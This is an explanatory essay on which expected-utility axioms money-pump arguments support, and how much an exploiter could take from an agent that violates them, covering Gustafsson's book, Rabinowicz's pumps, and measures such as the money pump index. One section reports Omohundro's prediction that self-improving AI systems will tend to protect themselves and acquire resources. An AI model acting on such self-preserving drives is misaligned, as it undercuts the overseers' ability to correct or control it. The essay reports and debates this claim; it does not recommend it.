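# Which expected-utility axioms can an agent violate at little cost in exploitation?

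## What are the four axioms, and what does it mean to exploit an agent that breaks one?

Expected utility theory is the standard theory in economics and philosophy of how a rational agent ranks options with uncertain results. An agent that follows it gives each possible outcome a number (its utility), weights that number by the outcome's probability, and prefers the option with the higher total. The theory rests on four axioms about preferences: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Philosophers and economists have long defended these axioms with money-pump arguments, in which an agent that breaks an axiom makes a series of trades and ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. These arguments are much stronger for some axioms than for others, and the amount the agent can lose also varies.

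Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends all four axioms in this way and is the source of most of the definitions below. A final outcome is a description of the world that includes everything the agent cares about. A prospect is a probability distribution over final outcomes, and a sure prospect has only one possible outcome. The basic relation is weak preference, written X ≿ Y, which means that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y. Three further attitudes are defined in terms of weak preference.

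- Strict preference, X ≻ Y: X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not.
- Indifference, X ∼ Y: both hold.
- A preferential gap, X ∥ Y: neither holds.

An agent conforms to expected utility theory if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that, for all prospects X and Y,

X ≿ Y if and only if Σ u(o)·p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o)·p_Y(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o under X and the sums run over all outcomes. Utility need not rise in step with money. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has the example of an agent with utilities of 0 for £0, 1 for £100 and 4 for £1000. This agent takes £100 for sure over a 20% chance of £1000, because 0.2 × 4 is only 0.8, even though the gamble pays £200 on average. Ordinary caution about money is therefore no breach of the axioms.

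### The axioms, and an everyday breach of each

Completeness requires that, for any X and Y, either X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X. Someone choosing between an apple and an orange violates it if they prefer neither but don't regard them as equally good. Making one option slightly worse distinguishes this gap in their preferences from indifference. A souring of X, written X⁻, is X made certainly a little worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same; a sweetening, X⁺, is X made certainly a little better. If the chooser is indifferent, charging one cent for the apple makes them prefer the orange. If they have a gap, they still have no preference between the orange and the one-cent apple, even though they prefer a free apple to one that costs a cent.

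Without a test like this, the axiom would have no practical content. Gustafsson points out that an expected utility maximizer would be no easier to exploit if we replaced all its indifferences with gaps and changed nothing else. Completeness requires only that an agent would arrive at a ranking if it compared the options, even if it hasn't compared them yet, much as a calculator can add numbers whose sum it has never stored.

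Transitivity requires that if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. Suppose a drinker is choosing among three cups of coffee, with one, two and three lumps of sugar. The drinker prefers a sweeter taste, and can taste a difference of two lumps but not of one. If only taste matters, the drinker is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one, which violates transitivity. If the drinker also wants to cut down on sugar whenever two cups taste the same, they prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one, which is a cycle of strict preferences.

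For independence, let XpZ be a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The axiom says that if X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ YpZ for every p strictly between 0 and 1. In other words, mixing the same chance of a third option into both X and Y should not change the preference. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for sure to an even chance of $3 million, but also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. This violates independence, because the second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each option, yet the preference reverses. No utility function fits both preferences. With u($0) = 0, the first requires u($1M) > ½u($3M), while the second requires ⅓u($3M) > ⅔u($1M), which means u($1M) < ½u($3M). These choices are a simplified version of a famous example that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Allais's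 own pairs conflict with a stronger form of independence, and violate the form given here only if the agent has one further preference.

Continuity requires that if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that XpZ ≻ Y ≻ XqZ, where XpZ is a gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. A gamble between the best and worst options is therefore preferred to the middle option if the chance of the best is high enough, and the middle option is preferred if that chance is low enough. Someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, violates continuity if they refuse to take any risk of death, however small, for the second bar. Anyone who would cross a road to get that bar accepts such a gamble, because crossing carries a small risk of death.

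In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern connected axioms of this kind to utility. In its modern form, their theorem is that, for prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if some function u represents them in the way set out above. The textbook lists a fifth axiom, reduction, on which a lottery over lotteries counts as one lottery with the probabilities multiplied out. Gustafsson treats this as part of the algebra of prospects. The result is a representation theorem, which links one description of an agent's preferences to another. It involves no trades, prices or sequence of choices. Why a rational agent should satisfy the axioms is a separate question, and the money pump is one answer to it.

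### Choosing in a sequence

Gustafsson retells the earliest money pump in print, which dates from 1955. A professor has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (A). The dean also has contracts for an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank is worth a small cut in pay, but prefers C to A, because the difference in pay is larger. The dean swaps A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and charges $20 for each swap. The professor now has the original offer and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

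A decision tree represents a problem like this as choice points, or nodes, with branches that lead to further nodes or to final prospects. Some trees also have chance nodes, where an event determines which branch is followed. A plan specifies what to choose at every choice node the agent could reach by following it. To keep the tree small, suppose the dean charges only for the last swap. The professor first chooses between keeping A and taking C, then between keeping C and taking B, then between keeping B and taking A⁻, which is A minus $20. Suppose the professor still prefers A⁻ to B, and C to A⁻. The outcome depends on how the professor chooses.

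A myopic chooser treats each offer as if it were the last, accepts all three, and ends with A⁻. A naive chooser compares the results of all available plans and starts on one that looks best now, without asking whether they will carry it out. With cyclic preferences, every result is worse than some other, so the chooser needs a special rule for what counts as "best". Gustafsson considers a rule that allows A, B and C but excludes A⁻. The naive professor may therefore set out for B. But at the last node A is no longer available and A⁻ looks better than B, so the professor chooses A⁻ and pays after all.

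A sophisticated chooser reasons by backward induction, predicting its later choices and taking them into account in earlier ones. At the last node the professor would take A⁻, so accepting the second swap means ending with A⁻, and refusing it means keeping C. The professor prefers C and would refuse. Accepting the first swap therefore means ending with C, which the professor prefers to A. So the sophisticated professor takes the first swap, refuses the second and pays nothing. A resolute chooser also avoids exploitation, by adopting a plan (say, to keep A) and sticking to it even at a node where it would otherwise prefer another option.

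An agent with foresight thus avoids the dean's scheme, but if the offers come in a different order, backward induction leads an agent with the same preferences to pay. Backward induction also assumes what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, the principle that what is rational at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach from there, so options already passed up are irrelevant. Most versions of resolute choice conflict with this principle, and much of the dispute over money pumps is about it.

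### When a loss counts against the preferences

The agent must know all the offers in advance, because otherwise a loss may show only that the exploiter knew more. Suppose someone sells a concert ticket for $50, learns the next day that an old friend will be there, and buys the ticket back for $60. A buyer who knew about the friend has made $10, but nothing is wrong with the seller's preferences. The agent must also reason by backward induction, so that the loss can't be explained by a failure to look ahead. Gustafsson also holds the agent's preferences fixed and assumes that the agent cares about whatever it pays with, since a person who does not prefer having more money can give it away without being irrational.

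Even under these conditions, an agent can do badly in several ways that discussions of exploitation often run together.

The most serious kind of exploitation is a forced sure loss. The agent's preferences require every step, and however any chance events turn out, it ends up with a worse version of what it would have had by turning down every offer. Gustafsson considers the size of the payment irrelevant, because any payment for something the agent could have kept shows that its preferences are faulty. Measuring how much the agent loses through the fault also requires the size of the payment.

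A sure loss is permitted when the agent's preferences allow the losing steps but don't require them. In the apple and orange example, the agent has a preference gap between the two fruits, and a one-cent charge doesn't create a preference. The agent has the apple and can swap it for the orange; if it does, it can then swap the orange for the apple minus a cent. Neither swap goes against a preference, and an agent that makes both has paid a cent to get its own apple back. But it might just as well stop at the orange, and then the exploiter has only traded one fruit for another. Gustafsson accepts that a non-forcing pump like this is a poor way to make money, and so looks for a forcing one against incomplete preferences.

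An agent can also forgo a sure gain without paying anybody. It is less clear that this is a fault, because it can happen to an agent that satisfies every axiom. Suppose a trader keeps offering the agent another dollar, without end. The agent may stop at any point and keep the money, but if it accepts every offer, it must return everything and pay a penalty. Wherever it stops, stopping one step later would have been better. Gustafsson concludes that forgone gains cannot count as a sign of irrationality, since agents whose preferences are plainly in order can forgo them too. However, the example requires an infinite series of offers. With finitely many plans, an expected utility maximizer can find one that is at least as good as all the others and carry it out, so in finite problems a forgone gain still reflects a real difference between agents.

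The last kind of exploitation is an unattractive risk, which is what an agent that violates continuity can be led to take. The candy-bar agent would trade two bars with a one-in-a-million risk of death for one bar with no risk, and would do the same if the risk were one in a trillion. It almost always ends up with one bar where it would have had two. But it avoids a risk it wants to avoid, and the loss is never certain. Gustafsson calls the argument for continuity "almost a money-pump argument" and describes a rule that violates only this axiom, where no exploiter can lead an agent following the rule to a sure loss.

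### The claim that unexploitable agents maximize expected utility

These arguments entered AI safety through a prediction about self-improving systems. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that self-improvement drives systems towards an architecture based on von Neumann's work in microeconomics, and that such systems will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. The reason given in a talk from the same year (Self-Aware Systems, 2007) is that a self-improving system removes its own irrationalities and vulnerabilities, whatever its starting design. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales sets out a later version of the argument, which concludes that we should expect advanced AI systems to behave as if they maximize expected utility. Many writers came to cite "coherence theorems" in support. These would be theorems showing that an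 agent avoids dominated plans (plans whose result it likes less than the result of another available plan) only if it maximizes expected utility.

Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that there are no such theorems. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and its relatives are representation theorems and don't involve dominated plans. Dutch book theorems do concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem also involves dominance, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Thornley objects that Omohundro's own derivation leaves out completeness and continuity.

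Thornley is right on the narrow point, and Gustafsson's book supports him by spelling out the extra premises. Even the argument against preference cycles, one of the least demanding, needs six: (1) the agent uses backward induction, at least at nodes it can reach without an irrational choice; (2) it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could keep for free; (3) anyone who prefers X to Y also prefers some slightly soured version of X to Y; (4) decision-tree separability holds; (5) the series of offers is possible; and (6) preferences that would force an irrational choice in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. A critic can reject any of these without making a mathematical error. Thornley himself disputes separability, proposing that an agent with gaps in its preferences remember what it has turned down.

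The arguments also depend on one another. Gustafsson defends completeness without the other axioms, but uses completeness to defend transitivity, both to defend independence, and all three to defend continuity. Thornley infers that if the argument for completeness fails, money pumps don't establish any of the other axioms either. That is true of the full axioms, but weaker versions survive because Gustafsson argues separately, without assuming completeness, against any cycle of weak preferences that contains a strict one, and against preferring X to Y while preferring YpZ to XpZ. An agent with incomplete preferences can therefore still lose money through other faults in its preferences.

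Omohundro's conclusion does not follow directly from Gustafsson's. Gustafsson's is about what rationality requires, and he says that the argument against cycles does not aim to show that they are likely to have bad effects, or that anyone is likely to meet the offers in question. Omohundro's is a prediction about real systems, so it depends on which offers a system will face, how much it would lose by accepting them, and whether the easiest fix is to change its preferences or only the way it chooses.

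## How can the size of a possible loss be measured?

The margin of an agent's preference for X over Y is the most it would pay to have X rather than Y. This margin caps the fee an exploiter can charge at each step of a money pump, because the agent would refuse a swap that cost more. Suppose each of the professor's three preferences in the dean's scheme has a margin of $20. A myopic professor would then accept any fee below $20 for each swap, and could lose up to $60 in a round of three swaps.

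The dean could also get up to $60 from unequal margins, such as $1, $20 and $39, because only their sum around the circle matters. That sum is zero for an agent that puts a consistent dollar value v(X) on each contract X. This agent would pay v(C) − v(A) to swap A for C, v(B) − v(C) to swap C for B, and v(A) − v(B) to swap B for A. Unless all three amounts are zero, at least one is negative, so the dean would have to pay the agent to make that swap. The professor with cyclic preferences would pay something at every step, which no set of values v could produce.

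The premise that a strict preference survives some slight souring of the preferred option means that every margin is above zero. Gustafsson needs it to answer the reply that an agent could escape exploitation by preferring not to pay for anything. But it sets no minimum loss. If each margin is one cent, a full round costs the professor at most three cents.

A preferential gap has no margin, so the loss is limited by the largest charge that leaves the gap in place. If someone choosing between the apple and the orange still has no preference when the apple costs 50 cents, swapping the apple away and back can cost them up to 50 cents rather than just one cent.

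### Five yardsticks

A comparison of the axioms by cost has to settle five things about each violation.

- How much an exploiter can take in one sequence of offers. Margins limit each fee, and the total also depends on how many times the agent pays. (Some pumps can take arbitrarily large sums, if the agent's preferences stay the same however much money it gains or loses.)
- Whether the exploiter can repeat the sequence. Ten rounds with the dean cost up to $600 if the margins stay at $20. But a professor who has already lost several hundred dollars may care more about the next twenty, and then the margins shrink.
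- Whether the agent's preferences force the loss or only permit it.
- What the agent gives up to protect itself. A professor who resolutely keeps contract A pays the dean nothing, but turns down contract C, which this professor would have paid up to $20 to get. An agent that refuses every trade is just as safe, and misses all the trades that would have left it better off.
- How much the agent must know and remember. Backward induction requires it to know which offers are coming. A rule against accepting anything worse than an option it has already refused requires it to remember those options.

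The amount taken is the easiest of these to express as a number, but a dollar figure means little without something to compare it with. The professor's $60 is 1.2% of a $5,000 salary but would be a much larger share of a week's grocery bill. Two formal measures therefore divide the loss by a suitable base.

### The rate of incoherence

The first measure comes from the study of Dutch books, which are sets of bets that an agent considers individually fair but that together guarantee it a loss. A Dutch book exploits faults in the agent's probabilities rather than its preferences, but losses from faulty preferences can be measured the same way.

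In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek discusses someone who gives heads and tails a probability of 0.2 each. This person thinks 20 cents is a fair price for a bet that pays $1 on heads, and for one that pays $1 on tails. A gambler who buys both bets pays 40 cents and collects $1 however the coin lands, so the person is certain to lose 60 cents. If the gambler buys ten of each, the loss is $6, although the probabilities are no worse than before.

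To remove this dependence on the size of the bets, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, divide the sure loss by an amount that one of the parties puts in escrow to cover the bets. The rate of incoherence is the highest ratio that the gambler can guarantee:

rate of incoherence = maximum over all sets of bets of (guaranteed loss ÷ amount in escrow).

The result depends heavily on whose escrow goes into the formula. The gambler's escrow is the 40 cents paid for the two bets, so the rate of profit is 0.6/0.4, or 150%. The seller has to cover a possible net payment of 80 cents on each bet, or $1.60 in all, so the rate of loss is 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%. Konek instead divides by the total stakes of $2 and gets 30%. All three percentages describe the same two bets, so a rate is of little use unless its denominator is stated.

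A high rate also does not always mean a large loss. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) gives an example in which exactly one of three events will happen, and a bookmaker will pay 60, 70 and 20 cents for bets that pay $1 on each. A gambler who sells the bookmaker all three bets receives $1.50 and pays out $1, for a sure profit of 50 cents. The gambler has to put up 40, 30 and 80 cents to cover the bets, so the rate of profit is 0.5/1.5, or one third. Leaving out the third bet cuts the guaranteed profit to 30 cents but reduces the gambler's stake to 70 cents, so the rate rises to three sevenths. A gambler would therefore leave out the third bet only when short of capital.

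The rate also doesn't always reflect how widespread the incoherence is, because it depends only on the most efficient set of bets. Someone who makes the same mistake about two coins can lose $1.20 on stakes of $4, which is still 30%.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, apply the total-stakes version to forecasts of stock returns. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of return, but 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. Betting a third of a dollar on each separate range, and a third against the combined one, guarantees a profit of about 1.1 cents. Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 to 0.199 per dollar staked. Nobody can trade at these probabilities, so the profits only measure incoherence. They don't measure accuracy, so a forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by exactly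 150% would score zero. The profits also depend on the questions, since asking about more events can raise the figure but never lower it.

### The money pump index

The second measure uses ordinary purchases. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) starts from the idea that a buyer who takes one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first. Suppose a buyer purchases bread and milk twice, at different prices. Each pair in the table lists the figure for bread first and milk second.

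| Prices | Bundle bought | Cost | Cost of the other bundle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ($2, $1) | (2, 1) | $5 | $4 | $1 |
| ($1, $2) | (1, 2) | $5 | $4 | $1 |

Each time, the buyer chose the bundle that cost more at the time. A trader holding both bundles could have sold the buyer the chosen one for $5 and bought the other for $4. After the buyer's two purchases, the trader would have the same stock as before and $2 more. The buyer spent $10 in total, so the money pump index is 2/10, or 20%.

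For a longer chain of purchases that contradict one another, let p_k be the prices at the k-th purchase, x_k the bundle bought, and p_k·x_k its cost. The index is then

MPI = Σ p_k·(x_k − x_{k+1}) ÷ Σ p_k·x_k,

where the bundle after the last one is the first one again. Each term in the upper sum is the extra amount the buyer paid for the chosen bundle over the next one in the chain. If the buyer could have kept that money, the term is a lower limit on the margin of the preference. The true margins may be larger, so a trader free to set prices might get more.

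An older measure, Afriat's efficiency index, is the largest fraction of the buyer's actual spending at which the contradiction disappears. In the bread and milk example it is 0.8, because the buyer's choices no longer conflict if one ignores savings of up to a fifth. Now suppose the first bundle would have cost only $2 at the second prices. The trader's profit rises to $4 and the money pump index to 40%, but Afriat's index stays at 0.8 because ignoring the smaller saving is enough to remove the contradiction. Echenique and colleagues construct a case with three purchases where the money pump index approaches 100% while Afriat's index is close to 1, which means almost no inconsistency. Afriat's index is a reasonable measure of how much error one would have to allow for to call the buyer consistent, but the money pump index is a better measure of how much an exploiter could take.

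Even if no trader exists, the buyer in the table has wasted money, because buying the same two bundles in the opposite order would have cost $8. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024) prove a general version of this in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*. They define the total money pump as the most a trader could make by rearranging all of a buyer's purchases, and show that it equals the least the buyer can have spent beyond what was needed to reach the same total utility, whatever their utility function. They also show that the trader can take the same average amount per period in the long run without foreseeing each purchase, as long as the trader knows how often each set of prices and each bundle comes up.

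The total money pump covers more than the money pump index does, including some losses that don't come from a fault in the buyer's preferences. Suppose someone buys one loaf at $1 and later, with more money to spend, buys two loaves at $2 each. They have spent $5, but two loaves at the lower price and one at the higher would have cost $4, so the total money pump is $1. Yet the buyer could not afford a second loaf the first time, and their choices fit an ordinary preference for more bread. The money pump index does not apply to this buyer, because it requires a chain of revealed preferences that contradict one another.

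### What the measures leave out

Neither the rate of incoherence nor the money pump index includes the chance that anyone will make the offers. Echenique and colleagues call their trader "a fictional character" and take no position on whether real traders drive inconsistent buyers out of the market. The expected loss would be the amount that could be taken multiplied by the probability of meeting someone able and willing to take it.

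Competition between exploiters can also reduce the loss. In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove that in a competitive market no consumer goes through a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with. The result holds whatever consumers believe about their own future behaviour, and for a wide range of non-standard preferences, including ones that a monopolist could exploit. If several deans were competing for the professor, one could win the business by charging less than $20 a swap. A loss calculated for a single exploiter is therefore best treated as an upper limit for an agent that can choose its trading partners.

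The money pump index also can't separate forced losses from permitted ones, because it is calculated only from the buyer's purchases. A buyer with a preference gap between the two bundles might pick either one at either price, and so might a buyer whose tastes changed between the two purchases. Errors in the recorded prices can also produce a contradiction, so Echenique and colleagues use the index to test statistically whether such errors could explain it.

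The rate of incoherence can account for gaps, but it leaves out the gains an agent misses by turning down bets. Schervish and colleagues allow a bookmaker to state one price for betting on an event and a higher one for betting against it. Someone who would pay up to 40 cents for a $1 bet on rain, and sell it for 60 cents or more, can avoid any sure loss and have a rate of zero. But they also turn down every bet priced between 40 and 60 cents, including any that would have been good for them.

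A lower rate does not always mean better decisions either. Suppose the person who gave heads and tails a probability of 0.2 each knows that the coin lands heads 20% of the time. Konek has them choose between option F, which pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and option G, which pays −1 on heads and 6 on tails. Going by their probability for heads, they choose G, which is worth 4.6 on average. Raising both probabilities to 0.5 would remove the sure loss, but they would then choose F, which is worth only 3.8 on average. Raising only the probability of tails, to 0.8, would also remove the sure loss, and they would still choose G.

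## How much can be taken from an agent whose preferences run in a circle?

The story of the professor and the dean comes from *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955), which credits the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. In the original, a department head charges a "Mr. S" $25 to move from contract C to B and another $25 to move from B to A, then offers him C again. Davidson and colleagues used the story to illustrate a simpler objection, that Mr. S can't make a rational choice. They argued that a rational choice is one to which the agent prefers no alternative, and whichever contract Mr. S takes, he prefers another.

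In 2013, Gustafsson proposed dropping the trades and offering Mr. S all three contracts at once, which would expose the fault in his preferences without an exploiter. Levy objects in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that preferences between pairs of contracts don't settle how Mr. S ranks the three together, so he may be content with his pick. Piper (2014) argues in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic* that a single choice can reveal only one favourite, and that it takes several choices to reveal a cycle. Whoever is right, only trades can show how much money the fault costs Mr. S, because a single choice doesn't measure it.

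### Making an agent with foresight pay

A professor who uses backward induction escapes the dean's original scheme by taking C and stopping there. If the professor would pay up to $20 for each swap and each costs $15, a myopic professor loses $45 in a round of three swaps, while one with foresight pays $15 once for a swap worth $20 to them.

Wlodek Rabinowicz found a way around this in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). The dean now makes three offers in all and repeats any offer the professor refuses. For simplicity, suppose the swap from B to A costs $15 and the other swaps are free. The professor would accept whatever the dean offered last. If they have taken C, accepting B next leads to A minus $15, while refusing it leads to B at the last offer. They prefer A minus $15 to B, so they would accept. If they have refused C, the dean offers it again. Accepting it then leads to B and refusing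 it again leads to C, so they would accept, because they prefer B to C. At the start, then, accepting C leads to A minus $15 and refusing it leads to B. The professor therefore accepts, makes all three swaps and ends up with the contract they started with, minus $15.

The argument's weak point is its assumption about what the professor expects to do after a mistake. Suppose they think that if they took the first swap, they would blunder afterwards and end up with C, whereas refusing would lead to B. They prefer B to C, so they refuse. Taking the first swap would then be a mistake, so the blunder they fear would only follow an earlier mistake. Ruling out this expectation requires the strong assumption that people remain rational, and trust themselves to be rational, even after they have acted irrationally.

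### Paying the dean to go away

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) removes the problem by reversing the order of the offers. In its Upfront Money Pump, the professor holds A, and accepting any offer ends the series.

| Offer | If the professor accepts | If the professor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $15 and hear no more offers | A minus $15 | The dean offers B |
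| Swap A for B, free | B | The dean offers C |
| Swap A for C, free | C | A |

If offered C, the professor would accept, because they prefer C to A. When offered B, before C, they would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So at the start they are choosing between A minus $15 and B. They prefer A to B by $20, so they pay the $15. They could have kept A for nothing by refusing the dean's first offer and the two free swaps that would follow, but they know they would accept the swap to B.

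This argument requires the professor to trust their own rationality only at points they could reach without a mistake. Suppose that refusing both the $15 deal and the offer of B could be rational. The professor would then still be rational when offered C and would take it, and they would know this when the dean offered B. But they prefer B to C, so refusing B would be irrational. Now suppose only that refusing the $15 deal could be rational. The professor would then still be rational when offered B and would take it, and they would know this at the start. But they prefer A minus $15 to B, so refusing the deal is irrational too. The argument works because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the series.

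One objection is that paying the $15 is sensible, since the professor can't make their later self turn down B and C. Gustafsson agrees, but blames the professor's preferences for the need to pay. Nothing stops the professor from keeping A except that they would later want to swap it.

Tom Dougherty has proposed another pump, which doesn't need backward induction. The agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C, and can swap a unit of A for one of C, a unit of C for one of B, and a unit of B plus a small fee for one of A. By the agent's own preferences, each swap is an improvement whatever it does about the other two, but all three together leave it with the original units and less money. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz point out that this only works for goods that come in units and whose appeal doesn't depend on how many the agent already has. The pump therefore suits a commodities trader better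 than a professor with one job. It also assumes that making one swap doesn't change how the agent decides about the next.

### From $15 to $1,000,000

In the table above, the dean can't charge more than the $20 margin between A and B. He can get more by also charging for the two offers he never expects the professor to take. Suppose C costs $15, B costs $30, and the opening deal costs $45. The professor would rather pay $15 for C than keep A for nothing, $30 for B than $15 for C, and $45 to keep A than $30 for B, because the contract they prefer costs only $15 more each time. So they pay $45 at once. By raising each $15 step towards $20, the dean can get close to $60, the sum of the margins around the circle. Foresight changes when the professor pays, but the limit is the same as for a myopic professor.

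Gustafsson and Rabinowicz construct a version of the series that runs for many rounds, in which each offer costs one cent more than the one after it. The last offer is C for $0.01. The offer before that is B for $0.02, the one before that is A for $0.03, and so on back to the opening offer, which is A for $1,000,000.02. The agent prefers each offer to the next one, even at the extra cent, so the same reasoning leads it to accept the opening offer and pay over a million dollars for A, which it already had.

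This result depends on the strong condition that the agent's preferences stay cyclic at every loss of wealth from zero to the full amount. For any neighbouring pair in the cycle, with X preferred to Y, the agent must still prefer X when it costs one cent more than Y, however much both already cost. The agent must also know about and reason through 100,000,002 offers. If its preference margins were $20 and never shrank, the dean could use steps of $15 and would need about 67,000 offers.

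### Describing the outcomes more finely

The professor might say that "A minus $15 when I could have kept A" is worse than plain "A minus $15", and that they prefer B to the worse one. They would then refuse the opening deal, while still preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Describing outcomes more finely is sometimes right, and can show that an apparent cycle isn't one. Levy retells John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could be in the mountains, but not when he could be in Rome. Staying at home is therefore two different outcomes for him, and his preferences don't form a cycle.

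But if every difference counted, nobody could have cyclic preferences, because describing the outcomes finely enough would always remove the cycle. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. A person may reasonably care about cowardice but, in his view, not about having once been able to keep A, because that chance has gone by the time the professor considers the last swap. He extends this to the opening offer of the upfront version, arguing that the professor can already foresee giving up A. This is harder to accept, since the professor still holds A at that point. He also concedes that judging what people may care about goes beyond a purely formal theory of preference.

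Even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, a professor who hates being exploited will still turn the dean away. The professor will then swap A for B, which they rank $20 below A if that dislike is set aside. The dean earns nothing, and the professor ends up at least $5 worse off by their original ranking than if they had paid.

### Refusing to start down a bad path

Arif Ahmed has defended cyclic preferences with a rule called self-regulation. An agent who follows it avoids, where possible, any option that could lead, through choices the agent would consider rational, to a result they would reject if they could choose directly from all the results on offer. If the professor could choose directly among A, B, C and A minus $15, they would reject A minus $15, since A is better in every way. So they refuse the opening deal. Gustafsson replies that the proof above still shows this refusal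 to be irrational. Ahmed answers that such agents don't pay, whether or not they are irrational. Gustafsson calls this irrelevant, and it is for his purpose, but it matters a great deal to how much an exploiter can take.

His other reply matters more here because it gets money out of self-regulating agents. Suppose the professor holds a ticket that gives an equal chance of A, B or C. The dean offers to leave for $5. If the professor refuses, the draw takes place, and the dean then offers to replace the contract drawn for $10, swapping A for C, B for A, or C for B. The professor would accept any of these swaps. Refusing therefore leads to equal chances of the three contracts at a cost of $10, while paying now gives the same chances for $5. The professor would reject both if they could keep the ticket for free, but no choice they make now will lead to that. Self-regulation therefore forbids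 neither option, and the professor pays the $5.

This assumes that the professor compares gambles by the chance of each result. If they compared them draw by draw, they would prefer to refuse, because each swap gives them a contract they like better by $20. The dean still profits, since over many draws he hands out and takes back each contract equally often and keeps $10 every time.

### Do infinite series exploit everyone?

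If money pumps also worked against people with sensible preferences, being vulnerable to one would not show that someone's preferences are irrational. An endless series of dollar offers, with a penalty for accepting them all, seems to be a pump of this kind. Each further dollar is an improvement, so it seems that anyone who likes money must accept every offer and incur the penalty.

Gustafsson shows that rationality can't require the agent to accept every offer. If it did, an agent with foresight would know at the first offer that accepting leads to the penalty, and would keep what it has. He also proposes a rule against choosing any option that could lead, through rational choices, to something worse than every result of the alternative. Under this rule, rationality doesn't even permit the agent to accept every offer.

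It is less clear what the agent should do instead. It can't just stop at the first opportunity, because the trader could begin by offering to leave for $1, with a $2 penalty if the agent accepts every later offer. Gustafsson suggests refusing to pay and then also refusing the first free dollar, since any later stopping point would be arbitrary. He presents this only as a sketch, and turning down free money is odd advice. But an agent that follows it at worst misses a gain, whereas an agent with cyclic preferences can be made to pay in three offers.

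### Intransitive preferences without a strict cycle

The coffee drinker who cares only about taste violates transitivity in a milder way. They prefer three lumps of sugar to one, but are indifferent between one and two and between two and three. Davidson and colleagues argued that such a person would trade the better cup for the worse one through a series of swaps between cups they like equally, but someone who is indifferent to a swap can just as well decline it. The upfront version also fails, because a drinker who holds the three-lump cup doesn't need to swap it for the two-lump cup at the end.

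Gustafsson turns these preferences into a strict cycle in two ways. One is souring, which uses small charges to break the indifferences. Suppose the drinker would pay up to 10 cents to have three lumps rather than one.

- Three lumps for 4 cents is still better than one lump for free.
- One lump for free is better than two lumps for 2 cents, because the drinker is indifferent between them at equal prices.
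- Two lumps for 2 cents is better than three lumps for 4 cents, for the same reason.

The margins of these preferences are 6, 2 and 2 cents. They total 10 cents, the same as the margin of the drinker's one original strict preference, so the indifferences don't increase the possible loss.

The souring route assumes that a small charge always breaks an indifference. This premise is a special case of transitivity, so anyone who doubts transitivity may doubt it too. Someone might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and remain so if Boston costs a dollar. Gustafsson admits that the premise partly assumes what it is meant to prove. He answers that an indifference which survives a charge behaves just like a preferential gap, so his argument against gaps applies to it. The souring route is therefore only as strong as that argument.

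The eventwise route, which Gustafsson first published in 2010, uses gambles instead of charges. Imagine a wheel with three equal areas, and three gambles that pay out in cups of coffee.

| Gamble | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| G2 | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| G3 | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

On red, G1 gives a cup the drinker prefers to the one from G2. On blue and green, the drinker is indifferent between the two cups. The argument assumes a dominance principle: a gamble is better if it is at least as good in every event and strictly better in one that might happen. The drinker must therefore prefer G1 to G2, and by the same reasoning G2 to G3 and G3 to G1. These preferences form a strict cycle, even though all three gambles offer the same chances of the same cups. If the drinker would pay a third of 10 cents for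 a one-in-three chance of the better cup, a full round of trades can again cost them up to 10 cents.

This avoids the circularity, because the usual counterexamples to transitivity don't conflict with the dominance principle. But the dominance principle is close to the independence axiom, so someone who rejects independence may also reject dominance.

Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, accepts that the argument is valid but thinks it covers fewer cases than it seems to. A drinker who is certain that the wheel won't stop on red has no reason to prefer G1 to G2, so the drinker's preferences no longer form a strict cycle. An exploiter can't fix this by building a fair wheel, because the drinker may not believe that it's fair.

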